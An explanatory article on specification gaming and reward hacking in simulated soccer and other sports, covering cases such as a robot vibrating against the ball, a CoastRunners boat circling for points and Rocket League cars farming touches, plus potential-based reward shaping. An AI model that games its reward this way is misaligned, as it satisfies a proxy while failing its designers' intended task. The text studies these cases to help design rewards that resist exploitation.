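# Specification gaming and reward hacking in simulated robot soccer and other simulated sports

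## How simulated athletes are trained and what can go wrong

Simulated sports are computer versions of games such as soccer, tennis and motor racing in which a program controls the players. Researchers use them to develop and compare methods of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. The designer writes the rule that assigns rewards, and the program has no other guidance on how to kick, when to pass or what counts as playing well. If the rule rewards something other than good play, the program learns to do that instead. A simulated player can then collect a lot of reward while playing soccer badly or hardly playing it at all, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking.

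### One player on an empty pitch

The simplest version of soccer has one player, one ball and an empty goal. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space*, trained neural networks on this task in a cut-down form of the two-dimensional simulator from RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition.

The learning program, called the agent, receives 58 numbers at each time step that describe the situation, including its own position, speed and stamina and the angles and distances to the ball and the goal. It then picks one of four actions (dash, turn, tackle or kick) and sets the details, such as a kick's direction and its power from 0 to 100. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network.

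Each run of the simulation is called an episode. The simulator places the player and the ball at random spots in the attacking half, and the episode ends when the player scores, the ball leaves the field, or 500 steps have passed.

After every step the agent receives a reward, a single number that may be zero or negative. The sum of these numbers over time is the return, and training pushes the policy towards a higher expected return. Most versions shrink rewards that lie further in the future. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, write the return as

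G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full. Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, used 0.993 for several of their soccer agents, in a game that runs at ten steps per second. At that value a goal ten seconds away counts for about half as much as a goal on the next step, and a goal fifty seconds away for about 3 per cent. So discounting gives a mild preference for quick goals even if the designer never thought about speed. Without it, a player who scores at step 10 and a player who scores at step 490 earn the same. Practice is a little messier than the formula: according to OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, researchers often aim at the plain undiscounted sum and use the discount factor only when estimating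 how good a situation is.

### Why designers reward more than goals

The natural reward for this task is 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else. This is called a sparse reward because it gives credit only for the outcome that matters. It matches what the designer wants about as closely as a number can, but the agent learns almost nothing from it at first.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. To score, it would have to dash towards the ball for many steps in a row, kick towards the goal, then follow the ball and kick again if the first kick fell short. Hausknecht and Stone judged random play "exceedingly unlikely" to produce even one goal in a reasonable amount of time. Until a goal happens, every episode returns zero, so the learning algorithm has no basis for distinguishing better behaviour from worse.

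They therefore added shaping rewards, which are extra rewards for intermediate behaviour that make learning faster. Their agent's reward at each step was the sum of four terms:

- the decrease in distance between player and ball
- 1, the first time in an episode that the player comes close enough to kick
- 3 × the decrease in distance between ball and goal
- 5 for a goal

A good kick sends the ball away from the player, which makes the approach term negative. The factor of 3 is there so that the ball's progress towards the goal outweighs that loss. With this reward, the agents learned the task in stages. They were earning small rewards for approaching the ball at around episode 1,500, learned to kick it towards the goal between roughly episodes 2,000 and 8,000, and started scoring at around episode 10,000.

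Three of the four terms reward something other than scoring a goal. Each of the three is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the desired outcome. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding proxies. In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They argue that knowledge about how to play belongs elsewhere, such as in the initial policy. Hausknecht and Stone built their reward by hand, though they called the need to do so "disappointing".

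Kurach and colleagues measured the effect of reward shaping in a full eleven-a-side match. One set of agents received +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. Another set also received +0.1 the first time its team held the ball in each of ten zones successively closer to the opposing goal. The table shows the average goal difference per match against the easiest built-in opponent, over five training runs, for three standard learning algorithms.

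| Algorithm and length of training | Goals only | Goals and zones |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 million steps | 0.05 | 6.23 |
| PPO, 50 million steps | 0.09 | 8.71 |
| IMPALA, 20 million steps | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| IMPALA, 500 million steps | 5.14 | 12.83 |
| Ape-X DQN, 500 million steps | 8.16 | 7.06 |

After 20 million steps, or about 6,700 full matches, PPO agents rewarded only for goals were still drawing on average. With the zone reward added, the same algorithm won easily. But Ape-X DQN did about as well without the zone reward, and IMPALA learned from goals alone once it had played long enough. The problem with a sparse reward seems to be mostly the computation it requires, so designers with less computing power have more reason to use proxy rewards.

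Even a sensible proxy reward can change the result slightly. In *RobocupGym*, Beukman, Ingram and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to kick a ball as far as possible. Rewarding distance meant waiting 200 steps after each attempt for the ball to stop, so they also tried a reward based on the ball's position and speed after only 20 steps. The agents trained with the second reward learned much faster, but their final kicks were slightly shorter.

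### Hacks, failures and tactics

A slightly shorter kick is still soccer, but training has gone wrong when an agent's proxy reward rises and it stops playing the sport. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The term applies to any method of optimisation, including artificial evolution, in which virtual creatures bred for speed have grown very tall and fallen over. Reward hacking is specification gaming by an agent trained on a reward, which scores high on the reward and badly on the intended task. In the best-known soccer case, a robot that earned a shaping reward for touching the ball learned to vibrate against it. The case appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a stored copy of a public list that Krakovna keeps.

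Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment, as well as the reward, as part of the specification, so an agent that benefits from a simulator bug is also gaming the specification. They attribute the fault to the specification, not to the learning algorithm, which is working correctly. Better algorithms may therefore not solve the problem, because a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. The weak one can then look better behaved on the same reward.

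Much bad play in simulated soccer is due to learning failure, not specification gaming. In a learning failure, an agent behaves poorly and also earns a poor reward because training got stuck before it found anything better. Hausknecht and Stone trained four agents with two unsuccessful methods for keeping numbers such as kick power inside their permitted range. None of the four could reliably reach the ball or score. With one of the methods, the agents repeated the same action at the same extreme setting on every step. On video, such a player could appear to have found a loophole, but these agents earned hardly any reward. Changing the reward would not have fixed the learning method, and agents that used a third method learned to score with the reward unchanged.

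Odd behaviour can also be good play. Hausknecht and Stone trained seven agents with the method that worked and compared them, over 100 episodes each, with a hand-written program that had won the 2012 RoboCup 2D championship. Three of the seven scored more reliably than the champion. They took longer over each goal, which made them more accurate, and the researchers observed that the reward put no real pressure on the agents to hurry. An engineer might have expected faster attacks, but the slower play still achieved the task, which was to score. If the task had been to score quickly, the slow play would have been a sign that the reward left something out.

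Whether a behavior counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer meant, and designers do not always know this in advance. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from unwanted to welcome, but concede that there is no objective way to tell the two ends apart. Their welcome example is Move 37, which startled human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against Lee Sedol. A goalkeeper in *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2025) sits somewhere in the middle. The simulated keeper never tires, so it can save more shots by moving more than a human could. This is excellent goalkeeping if measured by saves, but the designers, who worked with a professional goalkeeper, wanted a keeper that moves like a person. They added a reward for staying near the middle line and penalties for noisy movement.

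Another kind of failure shows up only after training, when an agent faces a new opponent. Kurach and colleagues trained an agent, A, against the game's built-in opponent until it won by an average of 4.25 goals. They then froze A and trained a second agent, B, against it until B won by almost 12 goals a match. Against the built-in opponent, however, B averaged a goal difference of −0.27. B had learned to beat A, as its designers asked, but what it learned did not carry over to a different team.

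In B's case the skill failed to transfer. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a different failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which the skill transfers but the intended goal does not. For instance, a player trained only on matches in which its team attacked the right-hand goal might, after the teams change ends, dribble past everyone and score in its own net. The reward would be correct throughout, but training would never have distinguished "score against the opponents" from "put the ball in the right-hand goal", so a high return would not show which goal the agent had learned.

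### The simulators

Most of the research uses a handful of environments, and they differ in how much of the athlete the agent has to control.

RoboCup began in 1997 with the aim of fielding a robot team that can beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. Its 2D simulator models the players and ball as flat objects moving on a plane. Its 3D simulator models two teams of eleven humanoid robots, each based on the Nao, a small commercial robot. The agent sends a target speed to each of the robot's 22 joints, so it has to learn to stay upright before it can learn to play soccer. In the kicking tasks that Beukman and colleagues built on this simulator, a fall ends the episode.

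Google Research Football works more like a console game. The agent picks from 19 ready-made actions such as "short pass", "sprint" and "shot", usually for one player at a time, while simple scripted rules move its teammates. The game includes fouls, cards, corners and offside. Physics-based humanoid simulations model the body in detail and build soccer skills on top of movement. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), the players' rewards include +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, along with proxies such as the ball's speed towards the opposing goal.

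The last two sources are commercial. In the video game Rocket League, rocket-powered cars knock a large ball into goals. Researchers have long used old Atari console games as a standard test, and several of these are sports games, including Pong, a simple version of table tennis.

### Where the recorded cases come from

Much of the public record goes back to a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published in 2018. It began with about 30 examples gathered from several older collections and has grown through a public submission form. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in 2020, and AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* gives more than 70. A modest share of the entries involve sports, including soccer, ice hockey, Pong, running and a boat race.

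Some rows are better supported than others. The row about the vibrating soccer robot cites a 1999 research paper, an ice hockey row cites an online video, and another soccer row cites a conference presentation of Google Research Football. Readers can usually trace a case to its source, which may be a full experiment or a few seconds of footage.

Krakovna considers the evidence for specification gaming strong, and it does show that specification gaming happens across many tasks and methods. It doesn't show how often, because Krakovna's list includes only exploits that someone noticed and thought worth submitting, and that Krakovna judged to be clearly hacks. Nobody submits the training runs in which the agent simply learned to play soccer, so the list can't be used to calculate a rate. It probably also leaves out some exploits, since a designer who quickly spots one and fixes the reward has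 little reason to report it.

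## Bonuses an agent can collect again and again

Computer scientists David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer. The robot stayed beside the ball and vibrated against it to touch it as often as it could.

The robot could earn the reward for touching the ball, then earn it again a moment later without doing anything in between. Touches look like a reasonable proxy for useful play because a player who reaches the ball normally does something with it. With a bonus like this, an agent can either finish the task or stay where the bonus is. A designer can calculate from a few numbers, before training starts, which option earns more reward.

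### The source of the story

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published the case of the vibrating robot in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, as an example of a shaping reward that changes the best policy. Their paper is about which shaping rewards leave it unchanged. They cite a personal communication from Andre and Teller for the case and did not run the experiment themselves. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a forum post that retells the case, Stuart Russell received the communication.

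Andre and Teller's own paper on simulated soccer, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), describes the team they entered in the 1998 RoboCup and doesn't mention a vibrating player. They produced the team by genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and mutating the better ones. Their scoring rule ranks goals and wins above any amount of kicking, and the reason they give is that winning is the only real measure of success.

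The published record doesn't establish how large the touch reward was, whether the robot learned by reinforcement learning or genetic programming, whether it was simulated or physical, how long it kept vibrating, or what Andre and Teller did about it. The story is credible, since it comes from the people who built the robot and the same thing has happened since, but it is an anecdote and nobody can rerun the experiment.

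### When touching the ball beats scoring

Suppose that a touch pays 0.01 and that the player can manage one on every second step. A goal pays 1 and ends the episode. A player who touches the ball now and carries on forever has a return of

0.01 + 0.01γ² + 0.01γ⁴ + … = 0.01 / (1 − γ²)

If the player instead goes for goal and scores in 20 steps, collecting no touches on the way, the return is γ²⁰. The table compares the two returns for three discount factors, including Kurach and colleagues' 0.993.

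| Discount factor γ | Touching forever | Goal 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.993 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 0.999 | 5.00 | 0.98 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the player should score. At 0.999, repeatedly touching the ball is worth about five goals. The best policy switches from scoring to touching the ball at roughly 0.994. The rows differ only in the discount factor, which sets how much distant rewards count, and raising it is enough to make collecting a previously harmless bonus the best policy.

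In this example, the player's best policy is either to score straight away or to keep touching the ball and never score. Each extra touch gains 0.01 and delays the goal by two steps, and if that trade is worth making once, it is worth making every time.

A time limit changes the best plan. Hausknecht and Stone's task limits episodes to 500 steps. If rewards are not discounted and the agent can see the clock, scoring immediately earns 1, and touching the ball until time runs out earns 2.50. The best plan is to touch the ball for 480 steps and then score, which earns 3.40. An agent following this plan scores in every episode, so a designer who counted only goals would see nothing wrong.

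Long matches give designers a reason to use a high discount factor, even though it lets small bonuses add up. At 0.99, a goal 300 steps away is worth only 0.05, which is barely a signal. At 0.999, it is worth 0.74. Designers can compensate by making the bonus smaller. In the example above, with a discount factor of 0.999, a touch would have to be worth less than about 0.002 for the goal to again be worth more than the repeated touches. But an agent that has never scored would then be learning from a signal one-fifth as strong.

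The numbers also determine whether the behaviour is a learning failure or reward hacking. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that touches the ball forever earns 0.50 when it could earn 0.82. It probably found touches before it found goals and got stuck, which is a learning failure. At 0.999, an agent that looks the same on video is reward hacking, because no other behaviour earns as much. Ng and colleagues attribute well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that are not potential-based (potential-based shaping rewards only the discounted change in a score assigned to each state). That may well be true of Andre and Teller's robot, but we can't check without the numbers for that robot.

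### A bicycle, a boat and a pinball table

An agent can also collect a bonus repeatedly by moving in circles. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

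If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and the goal is far away, the bicycle approaches the goal for half of each lap, is rewarded for a distance equal to the circle's diameter, and then moves back the same distance without penalty. The diameter is 1/π of the circumference, so circling earns about a third as much reward per metre as riding straight at the goal. But the agent can keep collecting reward by circling, whereas riding straight earns nothing more after it arrives. The fraction is the same for circles of every size, so the reward doesn't explain the radius of 20 to 50 metres, which probably reflects how tightly the agent could turn without falling over.

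*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal, one step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this pair of moves for long enough will earn more than 100. If each backward move also carries a penalty of 3, the pair loses 2, and the agent gains nothing by repeating it. Hausknecht and Stone's reward for approaching the ball already included this kind of penalty, because it turned negative when the player moved away.

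Later accounts of the bicycle differ from the original paper. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes it as riding in "tiny circles", although the circles had a 50-metre radius. In a version from Brown University teaching slides (2024), the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal is risky. The slides suggest adjusting the scale of each reward and call this tricky in practice. The advice is sensible, but it addresses a different problem from the one Randløv and Alstrøm described. Readers can check accounts of the bicycle against the original paper, which they can't do for the soccer robot.

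In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but none directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect how well it raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

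According to OpenAI, the agent's score was also higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way, so the circling was not a learning failure. The points came with the game, not from an added shaping reward, and the game's makers could count on people wanting to win the race. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, where anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced very well.

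Krakovna's list includes a similar case from pinball. An agent playing a simulated table moved the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers. It then nudged the table, gently enough to avoid a tilt, so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. This case is harder to judge than the boat because pinball players are supposed to score as many points as possible, and nudging is a normal part of the game on real tables. The agent did what the designer wanted if the goal was a high score, but not if the goal was an agent that could use the flippers.

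### Paying players to be near the goal

Soccer designers often reward position, because a ball near the opponents' goal is more likely to go in. Kim, Hwang and Kim (2022), in *Deep Q-Network for AI Soccer*, did this for a five-a-side competition between simulated robots. They trained two defenders and two forwards and wrote the goalkeeper's rules by hand. Their reward depends on the region of the pitch:

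- next to the opponents' goal, each player receives 10
- next to its own goal, each player receives −10
- elsewhere, each player receives 10 times the distance by which the ball has just moved closer to the opponents' goal, plus a constant between −1 and 1 that depends on the region

The simulator gives positions in metres, so a single frame with the ball beside the opponents' goal appears to earn as much reward as moving the ball one metre closer to it. No rule rewards scoring a goal, and scoring leads to a kick-off, which takes the ball away from the region that earns 10. Taken literally, this reward favours keeping the ball in front of the goal without scoring.

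This weakness is only theoretical. Kim and colleagues report no farming, and their results make it unlikely that there was much. In ten preliminary matches, the team scored 108 goals and conceded 66, winning seven, losing two and drawing one. It then reached the last 16 of an international competition with 130 entries.

The rest of the set-up probably kept the team from exploiting its reward. A player can only choose to move to one of four spots, above, below, left or right of the ball. Four players who always run at the ball will tend to knock it around, and near the goal some of those knocks go in. The simulator also restarts play if the ball moves slower than 0.4 metres per second for four seconds, so a team can't just keep the ball still. The restricted movement also made the forwards tend to score own goals, so Kim and colleagues added a hand-written rule that makes them wait elsewhere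 whenever the ball is near their own goal.

Rewarding the agent only once for each zone is a simpler protection. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the zone reward from Google Research Football in a short scenario where one attacker faces a goalkeeper and several defenders. The attacker gets 0.1 for each of ten zones and 1 for a goal, so it can earn at most 2 in an episode. Once it has collected a zone's bonus, waiting there earns nothing. The ten bonuses together are still worth as much as the goal, which is a lot for a reward meant only to guide the agent, but the agent doesn't have to give up any of them to score.

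### Paying for possession and passes

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a system called *TiZero* to control all ten outfield players in full matches of Google Research Football. The team receives 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding, 0.05 for a successful pass and 0.0001 for every step on which it controls the ball. A match lasts 3,000 steps, and the discount factor is 0.999.

A team that kept the ball for the whole match would earn a possession bonus of 0.3 without discounting, or about 0.1 with it. Both totals are far below the reward for a goal, so a team can't earn more by holding the ball than by scoring.

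The passing bonus is much bigger. Twenty passes are worth a goal before discounting. If a goal ended the match, a pass every 51 steps, or about every five seconds, would be worth as much as scoring immediately, by the same formula as for touches. But in a full match play continues after a goal, so the team gives up only the passes it would have made around the restart, and scoring usually earns more reward.

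The reward is also zero-sum, so two teams can't both gain by letting each other pass. Lin and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for a successful pass "before a goal". This may mean that only passes leading to a goal count, in which case passing without scoring earns no bonus, but the wording is ambiguous.

TiZero's agents show no sign of farming the passing bonus. They averaged 19.2 passes and 3.42 goals per match and won 85 per cent of their matches against a range of opponents. Even if every pass had earned the bonus, passing would have added only 0.96 to the reward per match, far less than goals did. Rival systems averaged between 4 and 11.5 passes, and Lin and colleagues interpret TiZero's higher figure as teamwork. The bonus may have encouraged this passing, but they report no version trained without it for comparison.

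A later reimplementation of TiZero is harder to interpret. Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, rebuilt it at the game company Electronic Arts with a simpler network and trained it for about a week, compared with 45 days for the original. They also give a reward of 0.05 for a successful pass, but their description omits the phrase about a goal. Against the simulator's built-in opponent, their best agents averaged about 31 passes per match, roughly two-thirds of them successful, but only 0.66 shots, of which about one in 18 went in. Multiplying these averages gives a reward of around 1.0 per match from passing and 0.04 from scoring, before subtracting whatever the opponent earned.

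That looks a lot like farming, but a weak team that can't get near the goal would also pass the ball around without shooting. These agents had little training and had met the built-in opponent only in the first of their training scenarios. The number of passes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 22. However, the agents had to win a set share of games to progress from one scenario to the next, and they got through all ten, so they had learned to do more than pass. Baghi and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking. They also don't report training the same team without the passing bonus, which would help to settle the question.

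Baghi and colleagues also tried a variant in which another network learns an additional reward during training. Its agents had the most possession of any version, with a count of about 1,009 per match compared with 646 for the plain reimplementation, but they made only five or six passes and scored no goals. Baghi and colleagues say the method often seems to reach an "extreme policy" on possession.

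The fixed possession bonus is probably not the cause. If the count is in steps, 1,009 steps earn only 0.10, and the plain version had the same bonus without the same result. The learned reward may have contributed, but Baghi and colleagues suspect that the agents overfitted to walking the ball into the goal, an easy trick that works only in the early scenarios. The agents got stuck after the eighth of ten scenarios. If so, the problem is closer to a learning failure than to reward hacking.

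### Touching the ball in Rocket League

The clearest recent case of bonus farming in a soccer-like game comes from *RL2*, a student project. Raman, Chillale and colleagues (2025) trained cars to play Rocket League with a mixture of rewards, including one for touching the ball. An episode ended when a car scored or when neither car had touched the ball for 30 seconds. In some episodes both cars just kept touching the ball.

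Each touch earned a reward and restarted the 30-second clock, so the cars could prolong the episode indefinitely. The opponent also earned touch rewards, so it had little reason to take the ball away, as an opponent in ordinary soccer would. Raman and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking. They don't report how often it happened or how large the touch reward was, so we can't tell whether repeatedly touching the ball was the best policy.

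The touching didn't stop the project from producing cars that score. Raman and colleagues got more stable learning by training in stages. They first rewarded only facing, approaching and touching the ball, then the ball's speed and direction towards the goal, and finally putting pressure on the opponent. They also trained further with smaller weights on everything except goals. Both steps make a touch worth less once the car no longer needs that reward to guide it, but Raman and colleagues don't report whether they got rid of the touching.

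The project started from a common setup. The beginners' tutorial for RLGym, the project's toolkit, also rewards goals and touches and uses the same 30-second timeout. The tutorial presents the timeout as a way to avoid wasting time on unproductive episodes. It ends an episode in which the cars drive around aimlessly, but never one in which they keep tapping the ball. Bot Wheels, another student project, warns that bots might "farm" unnecessary touches, though the students predicted this and did not observe it.

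More experienced builders manage the risk mostly through the size of the bonuses. The *RLGym PPO Guide*, which a bot builder wrote for newcomers, recommends giving continuous rewards much smaller weights than rewards for events, such as goals, because an agent can collect continuous rewards on every step. In its example, a goal is worth 10, and driving towards the ball at full speed earns 0.01 per step.

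The guide's reward for driving towards the ball has the same flaw as the bicycle's: it rewards approaching the ball but doesn't penalize moving away. The author chose this deliberately, because good play often requires driving away from the ball, and reports that it worked better in testing than a version with a penalty. A car could therefore collect reward by driving in circles, but only slowly. At 15 steps per second, even driving straight at the ball at top speed would take 67 seconds to earn as much as a goal. Circling would take more than three minutes, and by default the episode ends after ten seconds without a touch.

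The guide also warns against judging a bot by its total reward per episode. The total climbs early in training, then often levels off or falls as the bot learns to score, because each goal ends the episode and cuts off the smaller rewards. A better player can therefore have a lower total. When that happens, farming the smaller rewards would bring in more than scoring if rewards weren't discounted. Bots learn to score anyway, probably in part because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a reward five seconds away counts for less than half its full value, so most of the rewards a bot gives up by scoring carry little weight.

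A more direct fix for two cars taking turns touching the ball is to subtract the opponent's reward from the player's own, which the guide recommends whenever the opponent should be trying to prevent what the player is doing. The two cars' rewards would then roughly cancel out. The author reports that every good bot they have seen does this for at least some rewards, but that doing it for all of them adds noise and slows learning. Even with the subtraction, a player who can keep the ball away from the opponent could still collect touch rewards for as long as the episode lasts.

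## Shaping rewards that cannot be farmed

Shrinking a touch bonus, or subtracting what the opponent collects, makes farming less rewarding but still possible. Designers can go further by penalizing the agent for giving up what it was rewarded for, giving each bonus only once, valuing bonuses so far below goals that their total never equals the reward for one goal, or phasing them out during training. Researchers have tried all four methods in simulated soccer, and each has a drawback.

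### Charging for lost progress

Ng and colleagues start by giving every state a score, where a state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. They call the score a potential and write it Φ. In soccer, the potential might be high when the ball is near the opponents' goal and low when it is near the player's own. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the shaping reward

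F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

so the agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls.

The theorem states that adding the shaping reward F doesn't change which policies are optimal.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. These Q-values obey the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards:

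Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is an average over whatever is left to chance, and max picks the best next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets add up to the shaped reward, which is the original reward plus F. So Q − Φ obeys the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ is the true value of each action in the shaped task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. According to Ng and colleagues, the same subtraction works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

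This removes the profit from vibrating against the ball. Suppose that touching the ball has a potential of c and not touching it has a potential of 0. Breaking contact costs c. Regaining it on the next step pays γc, which discounting reduces to γ²c. One full vibration therefore earns

−c + γ²c = −c(1 − γ²)

which is a small loss. With c = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.999, the player loses about 0.00002 per vibration, whereas the plain bonus paid 0.01 per touch.

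A player who starts in contact with the ball loses the same discounted total, c, from the shaping whether it vibrates forever, stays in contact forever or walks away. Staying in contact loses (1 − γ)c per step, while walking away loses all of c on the first step. Since the total is the same in all three cases, the agent can only do better by scoring.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of shaping can make a bad policy the best one unless the designer assumes something more about the task. Teaching slides from Brown University explain the case without discounting intuitively. If an agent can return to a state it has already visited, the shaping rewards around that loop must add up to zero, because if they add up to more, the agent gains reward each time it repeats the loop.

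The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. A designer who knows how long a match lasts can often show that a particular bonus is too small to matter, as with TiZero's reward for possession. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

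### Where the guarantee stops helping

The theorem needs care when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the shaping rewards over an episode of N steps. Almost all the potentials cancel, and the shaped return is

ordinary return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can influence the last state but not the first. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent prefers the state with zero reward whenever the discount factor is above about 0.1.

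The fix is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. Otherwise, a soccer player who puts the ball out beside the post would keep the credit for having brought it there. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the fix also applies when a time limit ends the episode.

Setting the final potential to zero also limits how large the potentials should be. When a goal ends the episode, the scoring step earns the goal reward minus the potential just before it. If the goal is worth 1 and that potential is 3, the agent receives a reward of -2 for scoring. Scoring is still the best policy, because the agent collected the 3 on the way, but an agent that has just scored for the first time may learn to avoid scoring. Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should stay between 0 and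 the value of a goal for an agent whose value estimates start at zero.

A second limit is that the shaping only gives the agent a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to play outside the reward. It also explains why the method is safe, since the agent can unlearn a wrong initial guess. Setting a neural network's initial values by hand is hard, so in practice shaping is the easier way to supply them.

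How much the head start helps depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, because every optimal action then earns zero and every mistake earns less. A designer who already knew those values would not need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues suggest approximating them. In a simple grid, they used an estimate of the number of steps left to the goal.

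Even the ideal potential can fail if the agent's value estimates start at the wrong level. Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can recognise the good one, while an agent that starts at −1 can keep repeating whichever poor action it tries first. Müller and Kudenko remedy this by adding a constant to all the potentials except the final ones, which has the same effect as choosing better starting values. But the constant can make every ending look too attractive or too unattractive, so this method suits tasks with short episodes less well.

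Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a small improvement, because F multiplies the new potential by γ. Suppose the potential rises evenly from 0 at the halfway line to 1 at a goal 50 metres away, and the game runs at ten steps per second with a discount factor of 0.993. Ten metres from the goal, a player has to dribble towards it faster than about 2.8 metres per second to earn a positive shaping reward. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can discourage an agent early in training from dribbling towards the goal if it does so slowly.

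Some researchers deal with this by leaving γ out of the shaping term. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, did so because the discounted version made training unstable, and they accepted that the guarantee no longer strictly held. The damage should be small. The plain difference can be rewritten as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

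The part in square brackets is harmless by the theorem. The rest is an ordinary bonus for being in a good state, scaled down to a hundredth of its full size when the discount factor is 0.99. If no potential is negative, an agent that collects this bonus forever earns at most the highest potential. Hausknecht and Stone's rewards for approaching the ball and moving it towards the goal also have this form.

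Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, a skill any humanoid soccer player needs. They compared a basic reward with two versions that added terms for an upright body, a target height and symmetrical legs, one as direct bonuses and the other as potentials. They ran each version ten times. All three learned to run about equally well, and the potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its final scores varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct bonuses and 2.03 for the basic reward.

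Potential-based shaping showed a clearer benefit when the researchers varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct bonuses made the robot hold the rewarded posture rather than run well, while the potential-based terms had much less effect on the result. A designer's wrong guess about the size of a bonus therefore does less harm when the bonus is potential-based.

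Potential-based shaping gives the designer less control over the robot's height. With a target of 0.60 metres, robots with the direct bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, and those with the potential-based term ran at 0.639. The potential-based term is designed not to change which policy is optimal, so it is unsuitable if the designer actually cares about the height. Anything that is part of the task has to go into the main reward, where the agent can exploit it again.

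### Several learners on one pitch

When several agents learn at once, there is usually no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. The potentials cancel along any course of play, so each agent's return changes by a fixed amount that no agent's actions affect. Lu et al. proved the same in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2011) for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The condition about endings applies here too, as Grześ argues that a non-zero potential in the final state can create a new equilibrium.

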